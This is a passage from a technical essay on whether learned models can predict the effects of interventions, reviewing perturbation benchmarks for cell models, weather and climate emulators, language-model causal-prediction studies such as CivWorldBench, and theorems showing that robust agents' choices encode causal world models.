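Critics argued that the metrics were at fault. A common one, Pearson delta, is the correlation across genes between the true and predicted changes from control cells. Mejia and colleagues point out that perturbed cells often differ from controls in ways that don't depend on which gene was perturbed. Suppose this shared shift has four times the variance across genes of the specific effect and is uncorrelated with it. Predicting the average of all perturbations every time then gives a Pearson delta of √(4/5), or 0.89, although that average contains no information about which gene the experimenter changed. If changes are measured from the average perturbed cell instead, this baseline predicts no change and gets no credit.

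Ordinary squared error has a different weakness, which is that it can favor a model that predicts no change over one that predicts the real changes. Suppose a perturbation changes 40 of 8,000 genes by one unit each. A model that predicts no change has a mean squared error of 40/8,000 = 0.005. A model that predicts all 40 changes correctly on average, but with random errors of about 0.1 on every gene, has a mean squared error of 0.01, twice as high. On the 40 affected genes alone, the errors are 1 and 0.01. Mejia and colleagues therefore give more weight to genes that respond distinctively to a perturbation. They also estimate the best achievable score by using half of the cells with a perturbation to predict the other half, which shows how much of a model's error is due to noise.

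*Deep Learning-Based Genetic Perturbation Models Do Outperform Uninformative Baselines on Well-Calibrated Metrics*, by Miller and colleagues (2025), extends this argument to 14 datasets and 13 metrics. It defines a well-calibrated metric as one that clearly separates an uninformative prediction from a near-perfect one. On such metrics, deep models beat the average, the no-change prediction and linear baselines, and in some cases even the additive baseline for pairs. *Systema*, by Viñas Torné and colleagues (2025), also aims to discount the shared shift, but found that simple averages performed about as well as three established models on ten datasets.

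Huber and Ahlmann-Eltze (2025), in *Benchmarking perturbation predictions*, accept that shared shifts inflate the score of the average, but see drawbacks in the alternatives. Scores relative to the average perturbation are harder to interpret, and it is unclear what a good baseline would be. Scoring only the most affected genes leaves out all the negative examples, so a model is not penalized for wrongly predicting changes in thousands of unaffected genes.

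The critics are right that a planner choosing which gene to target has to know how the perturbations differ, so a constant prediction offers no guidance, however well it scores. But the need for better metrics does not explain away the results for pairs, because the additive baseline makes a different prediction for each pair and also outperformed the models on the most strongly affected genes.

### Cell models in 2026

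The disagreement has narrowed but not ended. *Where Simple Baselines Fail* reports that simple baselines nearly solve about 40% of the cases in nine CRISPR datasets, so an overall average mixes cases where a deep model has little to add with cases where much remains unexplained. *A Pitfall in the Evaluation of Gene Perturbation Models* (2026) finds that researchers still disagree about which kind of model works best, and that they compute similar metrics over very different numbers of genes. In *A systematic comparison of single-cell perturbation response prediction models*, models that predicted overall gene activity accurately were often much worse at predicting the changes a perturbation caused, especially when those changes were small.

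Gaps in the training data explain part of the difficulty. All nine models in *VCBench* (2026) predicted the effects of perturbing pairs of genes better when more of the genes in those pairs had appeared in training. *The Delta Gap* (2026), which treats cell models as world models, tested genes absent from training. Its deep models' predicted changes correlated with the true changes at only 0.08 to 0.21, and a linear baseline did better. Using one model's predictions to choose similar training perturbations, then copying their responses, gave a correlation of 0.21. Using the true response to choose them gave 0.59. The training data therefore often contained a good approximation to the true response, but the model's predictions did not identify it.

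The annual Virtual Cell Challenge tests such models on experiments that the organisers keep secret. In 2025 it covered 300 knockdowns, which reduce a gene's activity, in human embryonic stem cells, with about 1,000 cells per knockdown to keep the noise low. Arc Institute's *Virtual Cell Challenge 2025 Wrap-Up* concludes that models were not yet consistently better than naive baselines across all metrics. Almost all were worse than the baseline on mean absolute error. The scoring rule did not penalise this, so the leading teams concentrated on the other two metrics. One of those measured whether each predicted effect was closer to its own true effect than to the true effects of other knockdowns, and a participating team showed that enlarging the predictions raised the score.

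The 2026 task was harder. Entrants received data on unperturbed cells from six cell lines and a list of genes, and had to predict the effect of knocking down each gene (Arc Institute, *The 2026 Virtual Cell Challenge*, 2026). They got no perturbation data from those lines but could use such data from any other source. Illumina (2026), which makes gene-sequencing machines, announced that its team had won with the help of its own large atlas of perturbed cells. Two independent researchers came second using public data.

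According to DeepTech深科技's *Arc虚拟细胞大赛出结果了，前七名都用真实实验找答案* (2026), the top five teams all began with effects measured in other cell lines and adjusted them for the new one. Public data from two other lines covered 298 of the 300 test genes. The third-placed team had a foundation model trained on more than 37 million cells, but still combined its output with measured effects.

The models adjusted poorly to the new cell lines. For the same knockdown, the ten best models on the validation data predicted responses with a similarity of 0.77 to 0.89 between cell lines, but the measured similarity was 0.55. The winning model also predicted that a typical knockdown would significantly affect about 500 genes, when the real number was usually between 22 and 44. David Burke, an adviser to the Arc Institute, said that the models did not yet add much to a direct measurement from another cell line. The entrants'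 only information about the new lines came from unperturbed cells, so this is a fairly direct test of how much can be learned about an intervention from observation. So far, entrants have predicted little beyond what the lines have in common.

In *Predicting Transcriptional Responses to Diverse Perturbations with CellGemma*, Wang, Mahmoudieh and colleagues (2026) trained a language model on 564 million cell profiles and fine-tuned it on 15,905 perturbations across 235 cell lines. The model predicts how a response differs from the average response, so it cannot score well by repeating the average. Across 32 held-out settings, it recovered 49% of the achievable signal, while the average response recovered 33% and the best earlier model of similar breadth recovered 31%.

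CellGemma's gain over predicting the average response was, on average, larger for drugs than for genetic perturbations. In one large drug dataset, its correlation with the measured response to unseen drugs was 0.56, compared with 0.26 for the average response. For unseen genes in four cell lines, the gain was between 0.04 and 0.11. The researchers also used the model to search 15,000 compounds for ones that would make thyroid cancer cells display more GPNMB, a protein that certain engineered immune cells attack. They then tested candidates that were not in the training data in real experiments. Some raised the level of the protein and helped the immune cells kill the cancer cells, although the effects varied between cell lines. Using the model to choose which compounds to test is close to how a planner would use a world model.

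### Poking a weather model

Weather models train on records of weather that nobody controlled, so their training data contain no interventions and no behaviour policy. Pangu-Weather, a neural network from 2023, was trained on data for 1979 to 2017 from ERA5, a global record that combines observations with a physical model. It forecasts about as well as the best conventional systems. In *Dynamical Tests of a Deep-Learning Weather Prediction Model*, Hakim and Masanam (2023) tested whether it also responds correctly to imposed changes in the atmosphere that never occur naturally.

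They started from the average state of a season, x̄, which is smoother than any real day. Left alone, the network N would turn this state into something else, so at each step they subtracted the change it would make:

x(t + 1) = N(x(t)) − [N(x̄) − x̄] + f.

With f = 0 the average atmosphere now stands still, and anything that happens after a disturbance must come from the disturbance. The term f lets the experimenter keep pushing, for example by adding heat. There were four experiments:

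- **Heating.** Warming a patch of the tropics by 0.1°C a day produced the wind pattern that theory predicts nearby, and waves that spread to higher latitudes over 20 days.
- **Storms.** A local trough of low pressure over the western North Pacific grew into realistic cyclones in winter. In summer conditions the growth was much weaker.
- **Wind.** The researchers created an area of low pressure in air with no matching wind. Air first flowed towards the low, then turned clockwise, and after six hours blew nearly parallel to the pressure contours, as the Earth's rotation requires.
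- **Hurricanes.** Weak lows over the subtropical Atlantic faded, while those deeper than about 5 hectopascals intensified rapidly. One of the strong ones decayed when the researchers removed all the water vapour.

Hakim and Masanam found that the effects of a local change spread at plausible speeds. They had expected the change to affect the whole globe at once, since nothing in the training prevented that. They compared the results with theory and earlier studies but did not run the same experiments in a physical model, so the agreement is qualitative, and an effect that was 30% too strong could have gone unnoticed.

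Even so, this is a success for a model trained only on observations. One likely reason is that the current state of the air, which the network receives in detail, contains most of the direct causes of its state an hour or a day later. Another is that the training data include a wide variety of natural local disturbances. But the network's inputs omit some causes, including sea surface temperature, which can therefore act as an ordinary confounder. If somebody warmed only the air just above the ocean, the network might respond as if the sea were warm too and predict too much further warming.

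### Warmer seas and more carbon dioxide

Climate questions concern conditions further outside the historical record. NeuralGCM, which Kochkov and colleagues described in *Neural General Circulation Models for Weather and Climate* (2024), combines a conventional solver for large-scale air movements with a neural network for processes such as cloud formation. It too learned from ERA5. Given the sea temperatures of past decades, it tracked the global average air temperature well. It responded broadly as expected to slightly warmer seas, but Kochkov and colleagues found that it does not extrapolate to substantially different climates. The obvious explanation is that ERA5 contains no data from a climate with oceans 4°C warmer than today's.

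One remedy is to train on a physical simulator, in which researchers can set carbon dioxide to any level. Clark and colleagues did this in *ACE2-SOM* (2024), using simulations with one, two and four times the present level. They joined their emulator of the atmosphere to a simple model of the upper ocean and compared its results with the physical simulator's. At three times the present level, which was absent from the training data, the emulator accurately reproduced the eventual pattern of changes in surface temperature and rainfall, and matched the simulator's changes in extreme rainfall.

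The emulator failed when carbon dioxide suddenly quadrupled. In the physical simulator, the ocean delays the warming for years, but the emulator's atmosphere moved towards its final warm state much too quickly and violated the conservation of energy. Each training run was an intervention on carbon dioxide, but the climate in every run had already reached equilibrium, so high carbon dioxide always came with a warm ocean. The emulator could therefore predict a warm climate from high carbon dioxide without learning how carbon dioxide causes warming. In the first years after a sudden increase, carbon dioxide is high while the ocean is still cool, and no training run included that combination.

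## Language models as predictors of interventions

A language model learns to predict each token (a word or part of a word) from the text before it. If the text describes a situation, an action and then the result, a language model acts as a world model when it predicts the result.

The survey *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026) calls such systems text world models. Given a web page and a click, for example, a text world model predicts the next page, so an agent can compare several clicks before making one. *From Word to World* (2025) explains that developers can build a text world model by putting a few examples in a language model's prompt or by training the language model on recorded interactions. Zhu points out that the order of the text matters. A model that reads the action before the result learns P(result | history, action), while one that reads the result before the action learns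 which action probably led to it.

Confounding can bias predictions of the result of an intervention, as in the hospital example. If engineers mostly restart a server after users complain, and the logs omit the complaints, a model trained on those logs will predict trouble after a restart, even if restarting prevents trouble.

### Text that reports experiments

Unlike the hospital's files, text also describes interventions. If a medical journal reports that 70% of treated patients and 55% of untreated patients recovered in a trial that assigned treatment by coin flip, a language model can learn the true effect by learning to predict the article. This is consistent with the causal hierarchy theorem, which concerns observations of a system that nobody interferes with.

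Pearl had written that a system that only optimises some property of observed data remains at the observational level. Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models*, reply that experimental results are still interventional when somebody reads about them instead of running the experiment. Descriptions of people debugging software also contain such results. *Active Causal Experimentalist (ACE)* (2026) adds that scientific prose contains many interventional claims, for example that clamping one variable breaks a spurious correlation between two others.

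Text also contains expert knowledge, which *Causality in the human niche* (Lange and Kording, 2025) names alongside experiments as a remedy for confounding. But text contains many correlations that people mistook for effects. Training rewards a model for predicting what people write, whether or not it is true, so high accuracy on held-out text does not show that the model's answers about actions come from trials rather than from these mistakes.

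### Learning how to experiment

No text reports the effects of interventions on a system that nobody has studied. Lampinen and colleagues argue that a model can still learn how to investigate such a system from records of other people's experiments. They tested this in small worlds with five variables, A to E, whose causal connections changed in every episode. An expert program set each variable in turn to see what it affected, then chose the intervention that would most increase a target variable. They trained a network only to imitate the expert's recorded actions.

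D never influenced E in the training worlds, but it was a major influence on E in the test worlds, where the network could run its own experiments. Lampinen and colleagues found that the network earned close to the maximum reward there, and that its choices were closer to the best ones than to those of simple rules based on correlations. Imitation failed in the earlier example of the two boxes because the expert knew something that the recordings omitted, whereas here the expert's choices depended only on experiments that the network could see.

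They also tested Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters trained only to predict text. It had to experiment to find out whether colour, shape or texture determined which object earned a reward. The four worked examples in its prompt covered only two of these features. When the examples included explanations or reasoning, the model could also solve cases that depended on the third.

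These results show that passive training can teach a model how to discover effects by experimenting, but not that the model can predict them without experimenting. In the five-variable worlds, the network had to intervene at test time because observation alone was not enough to determine the effects. Lampinen and colleagues also caution that their worlds were small and that active training usually works better.

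A model may also fail to use experimental results it is given. In *Evidence-Type Competition* (Xun, 2026), small transformers predicted the effect on Y of setting X in 50 synthetic worlds. Raising X raised Y in all of them, but a hidden confounder made the two negatively correlated in observational data. The transformers were trained only on questions about interventions. Those that received four experimental records predicted the right direction in 41 worlds and the wrong one in 4, about as many errors as noise in the records would cause. With two experimental and two observational records, they were right in 18 worlds and wrong in 19, and predicted almost no effect in the rest.

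In a small follow-up, deleting the observational records at test time largely restored the right answers, but doubling the number of experimental records did not. The transformers could evidently use experimental results, but the observations overrode them. Xun also found signs that the networks had learned a bias toward predicting positive effects, which may have inflated the score of 41. The networks had only 26 million parameters, but a version with 0.93 billion still reversed the effect more often when observations were present. These results don't show whether large language models make the same mistake when a prompt contains both a trial and a set of hospital records.

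### Recall and new experiments

A language model may answer a question about a familiar cause and effect correctly because it memorised the answer from its training text. *Realizing LLMs' Causal Potential Requires Science-Grounded, Novel Benchmarks* (2025) tested whether language models could reconstruct widely used benchmark graphs, and found strong signs that the models had memorised the graphs. *Unveiling Causal Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) attributes most of the models' apparent causal reasoning to knowledge from the training text. But *Causal Understanding by LLMs* (2025) found that models did no better on causal relations that appeared in their training corpus than on ones that did not. This is weak evidence against memorisation, because a model may need to see a passage a hundred times or more to memorise it reliably.

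Experiments published after a model's training cutoff are a better test. *Large language models can predict results of social science experiments*, by Ashokkumar and colleagues, tested GPT-4 on 70 American survey experiments with 469 measured effects. GPT-4 simulated people's answers under each condition, and the difference between conditions was its predicted effect. The predictions correlated strongly with the real effects, even for studies not published or posted by the cutoff, so recall of the results cannot explain the success. GPT-4 was about as accurate as people's pooled forecasts, but it overestimated the effects, by a factor of about two according to a commentary by Bickley.

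Simulating people's answers accurately is different from predicting how an intervention changes them. Li and Ji (2026), in *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects*, compared the two using a climate-psychology experiment with 59,508 participants in 62 countries. Three language models predicted individual answers with errors of 24 to 26 points on a 100-point scale, close to the 23 to 24 points for simple regressions fitted to human data. But their errors in predicting the interventions' average effects were about 9 points, twice those of the regressions. Across countries, the rank correlation between the two kinds of error was 0.10.

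Li and Ji then chose a prompt by how well the simulated answers fitted people in the control group, as a researcher would have to do before running an experiment. The best-fitting prompt, which included answers from similar people, increased the error in the estimated effects in eight of nine combinations of model and outcome. A prompt that made the models reason through a psychological theory reduced that error in eight of nine, but did not consistently improve the fit to individual answers. The models were small and are now old (GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite and Claude 3 Haiku), so newer ones may make smaller errors. The experiment still shows that choosing a prompt by its fit to untreated people can make interventional predictions worse.

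### CivWorldBench

Social experiments cannot be rerun from the same starting point, but a computer game can. Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *CivWorldBench*, use Freeciv, an open-source strategy game in which civilisations expand, research, trade and fight. Their benchmark has 475 worlds, each with three to ten computer-controlled civilisations. At a chosen turn, a language model reads three text reports on the game so far, usually 40 turns apart, with a summary of events. It then answers questions at three levels:

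- **Association.** How many cities or soldiers will a civilisation have later? Will an event such as the capture of a city occur?
- **Belief.** Which civilisation is most aggressive by nature? How fast do cities grow under this world's hidden rules?
- **Intervention.** How will the forecast change if somebody edits the game, for example by destroying a city or making a civilisation more aggressive?

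To find the true effect d of an edit, Li and colleagues run the saved game with and without it and take the difference. The predicted effect d̂ is the difference between the model's own two forecasts. Their score for effect size, which they call Capture, is

C = 1 − Σ|d̂ − d| / Σ|d|,

calculated for each type of edit and then averaged. A perfect forecast scores 1 and a forecast of no effect scores 0. Suppose an edit gives a civilisation four extra cities and the model predicts ten. The direction is right, but the score is 1 − 6/4 = −0.5. Any model that always predicts more than twice the true effect will score below zero, even if it gets every direction right.

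The table shows results for worlds in which the reports covered every civilisation. Forecasting skill is 0 for a forecast that extends the recent trend and 1 for a perfect one. Guessing would get half the directions right.

| Model | Forecasting skill | Direction of effect | Size of effect (Capture) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | 0.37 | 57% | −0.25 |
| Kimi K3 | 0.34 | 61% | −0.35 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.33 | 65% | −0.08 |
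| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.27 | 63% | −0.60 |
| Qwen3.8-Flash-Next | 0.26 | 60% | −0.57 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.25 | 61% | −0.34 |
| Inkling | 0.22 | 54% | −0.31 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.21 | 64% | −0.61 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 0.19 | 64% | −0.58 |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra | 0.08 | 43% | −0.63 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 0.03 | 57% | −0.65 |

GLM-5.3 was the best forecaster, but Claude Opus 5 best predicted both the direction and the size of effects. Ten of the eleven models beat chance on direction, yet all of them did worse on size than a forecast of no effect. In the benchmark's other settings, nearly all the scores for size were negative too.

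Better forecasters tended to make smaller errors about the size of an intervention's effect. Across these models, the rank correlation between forecasting skill and the score for effect size is about 0.75, but the correlation with the score for direction is only about 0.25. This comparison is rough because Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol were given only a tenth of the questions to save money.

Li and colleagues estimate that randomness would limit even a forecaster who knew the game's full state and rules to a score of 0.39 for effect size. But randomness does not explain the negative scores, since a model could always get 0 by predicting no effect.

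Li and colleagues blame the models' over-reaction to edits. The models also changed their forecasts about as much for placebo edits, such as raising a civilisation's aggression by 3 points instead of 90, as for real ones. Part of the change may be random variation, because a model's two forecasts come from separate prompts. The published error ranges do not measure how much a model's forecasts vary when it gets the same prompt again.

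GPT-5.6 Sol predicted the effects of interventions better when it knew more about the game's rules. When it had a manual and software tools, its score for effect size rose from −0.60 to 0.13, and it predicted the direction of 76% of effects correctly. In a separate experiment, it predicted interventions better when it wrote a small simulator of the game and ran it 50 times than when it reasoned freely.

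### Training agents to predict

Some developers train language-model agents to predict what they will observe next, hoping this will help them act better. A better world model could explain why an agent completes more tasks after this training. Che, Yan and colleagues (2026) tested this explanation in *Does Learning to Predict the World Help Agents Act?* by corrupting the predictions that the training rewarded.

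The experiments used a language model with about 7 billion parameters and ALFWorld, a text game of household tasks such as heating an apple and putting it in the bin. In ordinary training, the model receives the history and an action, predicts the next observation, and gets a higher reward the closer its prediction is to the real one. In the mismatched version, the reward depends on the prediction's similarity to a real observation from a different moment. In a third version, a coin flip determines the reward.

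| Training | Correct predictions | Success in one attempt | Tasks solved within 64 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.75% | 11.48% | 56.20% |
| True observations | 57.00% | 37.30% | 83.94% |
| Mismatched observations | 27.25% | 34.55% | 83.21% |
| Coin flip | 52.75% | 30.41% | 87.23% |

Training with mismatched observations instead of true ones cut prediction accuracy by 29.8 percentage points but reduced the single-attempt success rate by only 2.75 points. About 89% of the improvement over the untrained model remained, and 73% remained even when a coin flip decided the reward. Che and colleagues found that all three kinds of training made the agent consider more alternatives, produce fewer invalid actions and get stuck in fewer loops. These habits help in ALFWorld whether or not the agent's predictions are right.

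The agent in these tests could choose from a list of allowed actions. When the researchers removed the list, the agent succeeded 8.95% of the time after training on true observations and 14.52% of the time after training on mismatched ones. In ScienceWorld, a text game about scientific tasks, training on mismatched observations reduced prediction accuracy from 72% to 10%, but success in one attempt fell only from 1.65% to 1.14%.

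A rise in task success is therefore poor evidence that an agent's world model has improved, unless a control such as mismatched training rules out other causes. But the agent could act without consulting its predictions, so the audit does not show that accurate predictions are useless. Che and colleagues also cite a Rubik's cube experiment in which networks that represented the cube's state more accurately gained more from later training.

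Li and colleagues test usefulness more directly by changing only the language model that advises the acting agent. In Freeciv, advice from GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 raised the agent's score by 1.40 and 1.28 points compared with letting the agent review its own plans. Kimi K3, the best forecaster of the four advisers, did better than both on the association questions, but its advice was the worst and lowered the score by 0.66 points. Four advisers are too few to establish a pattern.

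## What an agent's choices reveal about its causal model

An agent can do well in ALFWorld even when its predictions are poor. In *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models*, Richens and Everitt (2024) study a much harder standard, which requires an agent to choose well after a wide range of changes to its environment. They prove that if an agent meets this standard, its choices are enough to work out a causal model of the environment.

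### Local interventions and regret

In their setting, the agent makes a single decision, sometimes after observing a few variables. Its utility depends on the decision and the state of the environment. Before the decision, somebody may carry out a local intervention, which replaces a variable's value v with f(v), where the function f does not depend on any other variable. Examples include setting a variable to a constant, moving an object 10 cm to the left, and flipping a switch. These interventions are possible whatever the causal structure, whereas making Y depend on X would create a loop if Y already causes X.

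A mixture carries out one of several local interventions at random. The agent knows the probabilities but not which intervention occurred. Its regret is at most δ if its expected utility under every mixture is within δ of the best possible.

Richens and Everitt prove three theorems:

- If the agent's choices are optimal under all mixtures of local interventions, they determine the causal diagram and the probabilities of all the variables that affect its utility.
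- If its regret is at most δ, its choices determine an approximate model. For small δ, the errors in the probabilities grow in proportion to δ. Every causal link in the recovered diagram is real, but weak links may be missing.
- Anyone who has the correct causal model can find the optimal choice under any of these interventions. If the model's probabilities are slightly wrong, the resulting regret is proportional to the error.

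The first two theorems hold for almost all environments. One exception is an environment where one variable affects how much another variable fluctuates but not its average, and only the average matters for the decision. The theorems are compatible with the causal hierarchy theorem because an agent's choices under interventions are not observational data.

### Finding a switching point

A hypothetical example shows how the proof works. A program that manages a building must decide whether to send a plumber to a cellar it cannot see. A visit is worth 1 if the cellar has flooded and −1 if it is dry, and sending nobody is worth 0, so the best policy is to send a plumber whenever the probability of a flood is above 1/2. An observer knows these payoffs and wants to find p, the probability of a flood when somebody has shut a certain valve.

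The observer tells the program that somebody will shut the valve with probability q, and will otherwise flood the cellar with a hose. The probability of a flood is then

q·p + (1 − q)·1 = 1 − q(1 − p).

The program sends a plumber at q = 0, because a flood is certain, and sends nobody at q = 1. As the observer raises q, the program switches at q = 0.625, where the two choices must be equally good. Therefore 1 − 0.625(1 − p) = 1/2, which gives p = 0.2.

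With the valve open, the program sends a plumber even at q = 1. The observer therefore mixes opening the valve with draining the cellar, which makes the probability of a flood q·p. The table also includes a third case, in which nobody touches the valve.

| Valve | Mixed with | Program switches at q | Probability of a flood |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shut | Flooding the cellar | 0.625 | 0.2 |
| Open | Draining the cellar | 0.833 | 0.6 |
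| Left alone | Flooding the cellar | 0.714 | 0.3 |

Opening the valve makes a flood more likely, so the valve affects flooding. If v is the probability that the valve is normally open, then 0.6v + 0.2(1 − v) = 0.3, so v = 0.25. We can therefore recover the whole model from three switching points, even though the program never output a probability.

The calculation of v assumes that the valve and the flood have no common cause. If a caretaker tended to open the valve before heavy rain, the observer would also have to treat rain as a variable and find switching points for it. The general proof starts with the variables that directly affect the utility and works back through their causes, one probability at a time.

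### Agents that make mistakes

Suppose the program's regret can be as high as 0.1. Around each observed switching point it makes both choices, so their values there differ by at most 0.1, and the probability of a flood must be between 0.45 and 0.55. From the same switching points, the observer can now conclude only that a flood has a probability of 0.12 to 0.28 with the valve shut and 0.54 to 0.66 with it open. These ranges don't overlap, so the observer can still tell that the valve matters. If the regret could be as high as 0.3, the ranges would widen to 0–0.44 and 0.42–0.78, which overlap, and the observer could no longer be sure that the valve matters.

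Richens and Everitt tested the method on 1,000 randomly generated environments, each with two actions and two hidden variables, one of which influenced the other. The method had to recover the direction of influence and the probabilities from the agent's decisions. When the permitted regret was 30% of the difference in expected utility between the two actions, the method found the right direction in about 90% of the environments, compared with 50% for guessing.

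The researchers calculated the best action from the true model and had each agent choose at random whenever the worse action was within the permitted regret. The simulation therefore shows that the method tolerates mistakes, but because the agents were not trained networks, it gives little evidence about whether trained agents meet the theorem's conditions.

### How much the theorems demand

Low regret under every local intervention is a very strong requirement. With 20 two-valued variables, there are 4²⁰, or about a trillion, combinations of local interventions, before counting mixtures of them. The proof uses only some of these combinations, but still far more than anyone is likely to test. A held-out test covers only one, the case with no intervention. Richens and Everitt expect that an agent with low regret under fewer interventions must still have some causal knowledge, though less than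 a complete model.

The theorems assume that the agent knows which intervention took place. This assumption does not weaken the conclusion, though it may seem unrealistic. An agent that does well without the information would do just as well with it, by ignoring it, so the theorems apply to that agent too.

These results also apply to an agent that learns afresh after each change. Suppose the program responds to every new situation by sending plumbers at random for a year and then settling on the better choice. Its final decisions would reveal the same model, but it would have learned the effects from that year's trials. If an agent can experiment after a change, low regret does not show that it already had causal knowledge.

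The observer also needs to know the agent's utility. If a visit to a flooded cellar were worth 3 instead of 1, the program would send a plumber whenever the probability of a flood was above 1/4. With the valve shut, it would switch at q = 0.94. An observer who assumed the visit was worth 1 would calculate that p is 0.47, when it is really 0.2.

The most serious restriction for planning is that the decision must not change anything in the environment that affects the utility. This holds for sending a plumber, which does not change whether the cellar has flooded, but not for a robot pushing a cup, which changes where the cup is. Richens and Everitt expect the theorems to extend to cases like the robot's, and say the assumption mainly simplifies the proofs.

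The theorems also imply a limit on what training can achieve. Suppose a classifier learns from pictures and labels, and the data fit equally well whether the labels influence the pictures or the pictures influence the labels. If a training method guaranteed optimal choices after every intervention on either variable, we could infer the direction of influence from those choices. Since the training data do not determine that direction, no method can give this guarantee from the data alone, however accurate the classifier is on held-out pictures. Unlabelled pictures from the changed environment could help, because if intervening on the labels changes the pictures, the labels must influence the pictures.

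### Recovering a model and consulting one

Richens and Everitt describe the agent's policy as "informationally equivalent" to an approximate causal model, but this does not mean that the agent uses such a model. The building program could store a table with the right decision for every intervention and every value of q. An observer could calculate from the table that a flood has a probability of 0.2 when the valve is shut, but the program would never calculate or use that number. It could not work out whether flood insurance is worth buying, whereas a program that used a causal model could. An observer could not tell the two programs apart from their plumbing decisions alone, and would need to ask new kinds of question or inspect their internal states.

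Choices alone do not show that a model is true either. Suppose the program wrongly believes that the probability of a flood is 0.4 when the valve is shut. It will then switch at q = 0.833, and the observer will recover 0.4. Just below that point, the program sends a plumber although the real overall probability of a flood is only 1/3, so its regret is about 0.33. The switching point reveals the probability that the agent acts on. To conclude that this probability is roughly correct, the observer also has to know that the agent's regret is low in the real environment.

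### Goals that take several steps

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) extends the approach to agents whose actions change the environment. The environment has finitely many states, and the agent can see the current state and get from any state to any other. A goal is a sequence of steps, such as reaching a charger and then pressing a button, or a choice between several sequences. The depth of a goal is the number of steps in its longest sequence. For every goal of depth n or less, the agent's probability of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible probability.

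The observer again looks for a switching point. Suppose a robot can pull a lever that opens a door with probability 0.3. The robot moves left or right at the start and must then pull the lever 100 times. If it moved left, it succeeds if the door opens at most k times, and if it moved right, it succeeds if the door opens more than k times. An optimal robot moves right when k is small and switches to left at k = 30. The observer divides 30 by 100 and gets 0.3, the probability that a pull opens the door.

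In general, if P is the probability that an action leads to a particular next state, the error in the recovered value is at most

√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

For P = 0.3 and goals of depth 101, the error bound is 0.065 for an optimal agent and 0.092 for one that is only half as successful. The bound falls as depth increases, so even an agent that fails often must encode accurate probabilities if it can pursue deep enough goals.

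The bound is much less informative about rare events. If P is 0.001, an optimal agent's error can be as high as 0.0045, more than four times P. An agent can therefore meet the standard without distinguishing an action that leads to an accident once in a thousand times from one that never does. Richens and colleagues also prove that if an agent is optimal only for goals it must reach in the next step, its choices give no useful bound on any of these probabilities.

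The experiment tested the method on agents trained in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumption. Even so, the average error in the recovered model was low, and it fell as the agents learned to achieve deeper goals, at about the rate the theorem predicts. The training data came from random actions in a fully visible environment, so confounding could not have misled the agents. The experiment therefore does not show what happens when an agent learns from the logs of a better-informed expert.

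Pursuing new goals requires less causal knowledge than coping with a changed environment. To plan its own actions, an agent only needs to know which states they lead to. Suppose one of its actions usually leaves a valve open and a cellar flooded. The agent can plan without knowing whether the open valve caused the flood or the flood forced the valve open. But it would need to know this to predict what would happen if somebody else shut the valve. So even a highly capable planner may have interventional validity only for its own actions.

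Like the theorem about single decisions, this one concerns information encoded in the policy. Richens and colleagues say it does not show that the agent uses a world model to plan.

### Agents that act at random or see very little

*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes two of the assumptions, that the agent never randomises and that it sees the full state. The agent must now achieve more than half of the best possible success rate, because an agent that chose between a goal's two branches by flipping a fair coin would achieve at least half, and its choices would reveal nothing.

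Cifuentes considers a version of the lever robot that sees nothing. The robot can choose left or right at the start and then move at random forever. This policy is optimal because, with no time limit, the robot will eventually pull the lever 100 times, even though it never knows where it is or whether it has succeeded. Only its first move reflects any knowledge of the environment, yet the theorem implies that it contains a world model. Cifuentes suggests that the result might fail if speed mattered. If the goals concerned the agent's observations instead of the true state, an optimal agent would not need to know the underlying world.

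The blind robot is a good reason not to read too much into the word "contain". The robot has to know how often the lever works, but it cannot keep track of what is happening, and most people would expect an agent with a world model to be able to do that.

*What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) relaxes the performance requirement to low average regret over a set of test goals, so the agent can do badly on some of them. When the agent sees the full state, its choices approximately reveal the probability of each next state after each action. If choosing an action has the same effect as setting it from outside, these are interventional probabilities, which are not enough to answer counterfactual questions.

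For agents that see only part of the state, Nayebi uses bets on what they will observe after a given series of actions. A yes-or-no bet shows only whether the agent thinks an event is more likely than not, because it should bet "yes" whether the probability is 0.6 or 0.9. The agent therefore chooses between betting on the event and entering lotteries with different known chances of winning. The chance at which it switches to the lottery shows the probability it assigns to the event. With K evenly spaced lotteries and an average regret of r, the mean squared error is at most 2r + 1/(4K²). With ten lotteries, the root-mean-square error is at most 0.05 if the regret is zero and 0.15 if it is 0.01.

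The choice of tests still matters. If the answer to nearly every bet is "yes", an agent that always says "yes" will have low regret without modelling anything.

### Predicting an agent in a new environment

All these results require an agent's choices across many interventions or goals, but an observer usually has much less evidence. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) ask how well an observer who has watched an agent in one environment can predict its choices in another. They assume that the agent maximises expected utility according to some causal model, and that its beliefs about the effects of its own decisions are correct in the original environment.

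In their main example, a medical AI chooses between treatments 0 and 1. Blood pressure, Z, also affects recovery. Naturally, Z = 1 in 40% of patients. Treatment 1 works for all of these patients and treatment 0 for half of them. The hospital then considers using the AI for people who take a second drug that sets Z to 1. Treatment 1 looks like the obvious choice, but the other 60% of patients might respond differently once the drug has changed their blood pressure. Bellot and colleagues construct two models that agree on everything observed so far and disagree about these patients:

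| Recovery rate after setting Z = 1 | Treatment 0 | Treatment 1 |
|---|---|---|
| First model | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Second model | 0.8 | 0.4 |

An AI with the first model will choose treatment 1, and an AI with the second will choose treatment 0. They have behaved identically until now, so the observer cannot tell which one the hospital has. Both AIs predict the effects of their own treatments perfectly in the original environment, which is a stronger result than high held-out accuracy.

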